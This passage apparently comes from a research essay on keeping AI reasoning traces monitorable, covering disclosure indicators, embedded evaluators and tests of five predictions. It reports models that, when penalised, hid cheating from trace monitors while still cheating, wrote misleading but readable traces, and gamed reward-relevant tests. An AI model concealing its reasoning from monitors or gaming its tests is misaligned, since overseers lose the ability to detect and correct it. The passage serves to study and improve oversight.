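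Developers also find it hard to follow the rule consistently. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen some traces only after it built an automatic detector for such mistakes and ran it on earlier training runs. It then checked whether seeing the traces had changed the graders' scores and whether monitorability had fallen during the affected training, and found no clear sign of either. It also repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got the same monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

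The outside reviewer from Redwood Research wrote that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the discovery had caused, but that it would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively. Investors read a 10-K with the same suspicion, but an auditor has at least checked the figures.

### Publishing indicators

Developers could let outsiders follow the decline by publishing measurements of it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored 21 possible disclosures on criteria such as how informative they would be and whether an outsider could verify them. They recommend five:

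- access to full traces for qualified outsiders, with relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a person can read the traces
- how faithfully the traces reflect the model's actual reasoning
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much the monitor gains from seeing the traces

Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none of the three reported every item on the list, though each item was reported by at least one of them. The developers define and measure the items differently, so readers can't reliably compare the developers. Davies and Bearman chose not to prescribe particular tests, partly because a fixed test would be easier to game. Loughran and McDonald had a similar worry about their word list. But without a prescribed test, each developer can choose one on which it does well.

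In April, OpenAI took a step towards a common standard by releasing most of its tests and the code for calculating the score, described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At least one other developer has used the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that a new model, Beam, and GLM-5.3-Flash are equal on some of them. Public tests make results comparable, but developers can also train a model until it scores well on them, so an evaluator would need some unpublished tests as well.

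There is little evidence yet that publishing indicators protects monitorability. OpenAI's report on Astra shows that a developer will sometimes disclose bad news about its own model. The report drew public criticism, including from a US senator, but OpenAI did not withhold the model. In the system card, the company promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds other ways to show that its models are well behaved, but it did not specify the limit. Google DeepMind has also reported that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, although it considers the traces still readable and informative.

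A high score on the readability indicator would not show that a trace is candid, because Anwar and colleagues' misleading traces scored nearly full marks on the same scale from 0 to 4. The indicator therefore needs particular caution, though a low score would still be a useful warning.

### Evaluators with inside access

Outsiders cannot check most of these indicators. OpenAI, for example, shows customers only summaries of its reasoning models' traces, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun to let selected evaluators work inside their companies.

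In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic likened them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they inspect. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. The comparison overstates METR's power, since a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish.

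METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of such access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say so, and it listed what it had been unable to discuss, which is more than shareholders learn about what a company's lawyers removed from a 10-K. But readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

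OpenAI announced its own programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the pilot appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

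According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. One of their four questions is whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. They may publish the conditions and limits of their work.

None of these programmes has yet produced results on whether inside access helps keep traces informative. The main argument for them is the weakness of the alternative, in which the developer designs the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. Auditors exposed only about one in ten of the alleged corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues traced, which is some reason to keep expectations modest.

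### Checking the five predictions

| Prediction | Result so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known surface cues lose their value first | Untested | No direct comparison between a list of phrases and a monitor that checks actions |
| Pressure on wording changes wording more than conduct | Supported | Open mentions of cheating almost vanished, while cheating continued |
| Evasion rises with its payoff and falls with its cost | Partly supported | Traces were less informative under a penalty and more informative when the reasoning mattered |
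| Honest complexity causes false alarms | Untested | No comparison of hard and easy traces on equally difficult tasks |
| Checks against independent facts outlast checks on style | Untested | The independent checks were not part of the reward |

The second prediction has the best support. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the monitor went from catching nearly all the cheating to almost none, while the cheating fell much less. Anwar and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models. Neither study tested the further claim that a penalty improves conduct least on the tasks models find hardest.

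For the third prediction, the experiments compared a penalty with no penalty but did not vary the penalty's size, the way a study of managers would compare those with more or fewer stock options. The evidence on how difficulty affects concealment is also indirect. Monitors usually do better with longer traces and when the important fact shapes the reasoning, but this could be because they have more to read, not because concealment is harder for the models. Potential gain can't fully explain misleading traces, because some traces became misleading when the model gained nothing from it.

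The first prediction may be too narrow. The monitor in Baker and colleagues' second experiment was a language model that read the whole trace, and it still failed, so training pressure can remove much more than a few telltale phrases. To test whether those phrases disappear first, researchers would have to train a model against a monitor and record how quickly a phrase list, a monitor that reads the whole trace and a monitor that checks actions each lose accuracy.

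OpenAI's tests offer a hint about the fourth. On some coding tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol because it mentioned dubious shortcuts in its traces, including some it had tried and then reversed. It triggered these false alarms by being candid about messy work, not by using difficult language. Similarly, Crowley and Wong found that some negative wording in company reports went with fewer weaknesses later. If a developer penalised such flags in training, the model would learn to stop mentioning the mistakes it had corrected.

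After the trace monitor had failed, the original tests still exposed the cheating in Baker and colleagues' study, and the hidden third test did so in Anwar and colleagues' programming task. But these independent checks did not affect the reward, so the models had no incentive to learn to defeat them. They did learn to cheat the tests that affected it. A fair trial of the fifth prediction would give the independent check and the trace monitor equal weight in the reward, and keep a third measure of conduct that the model is never trained on.
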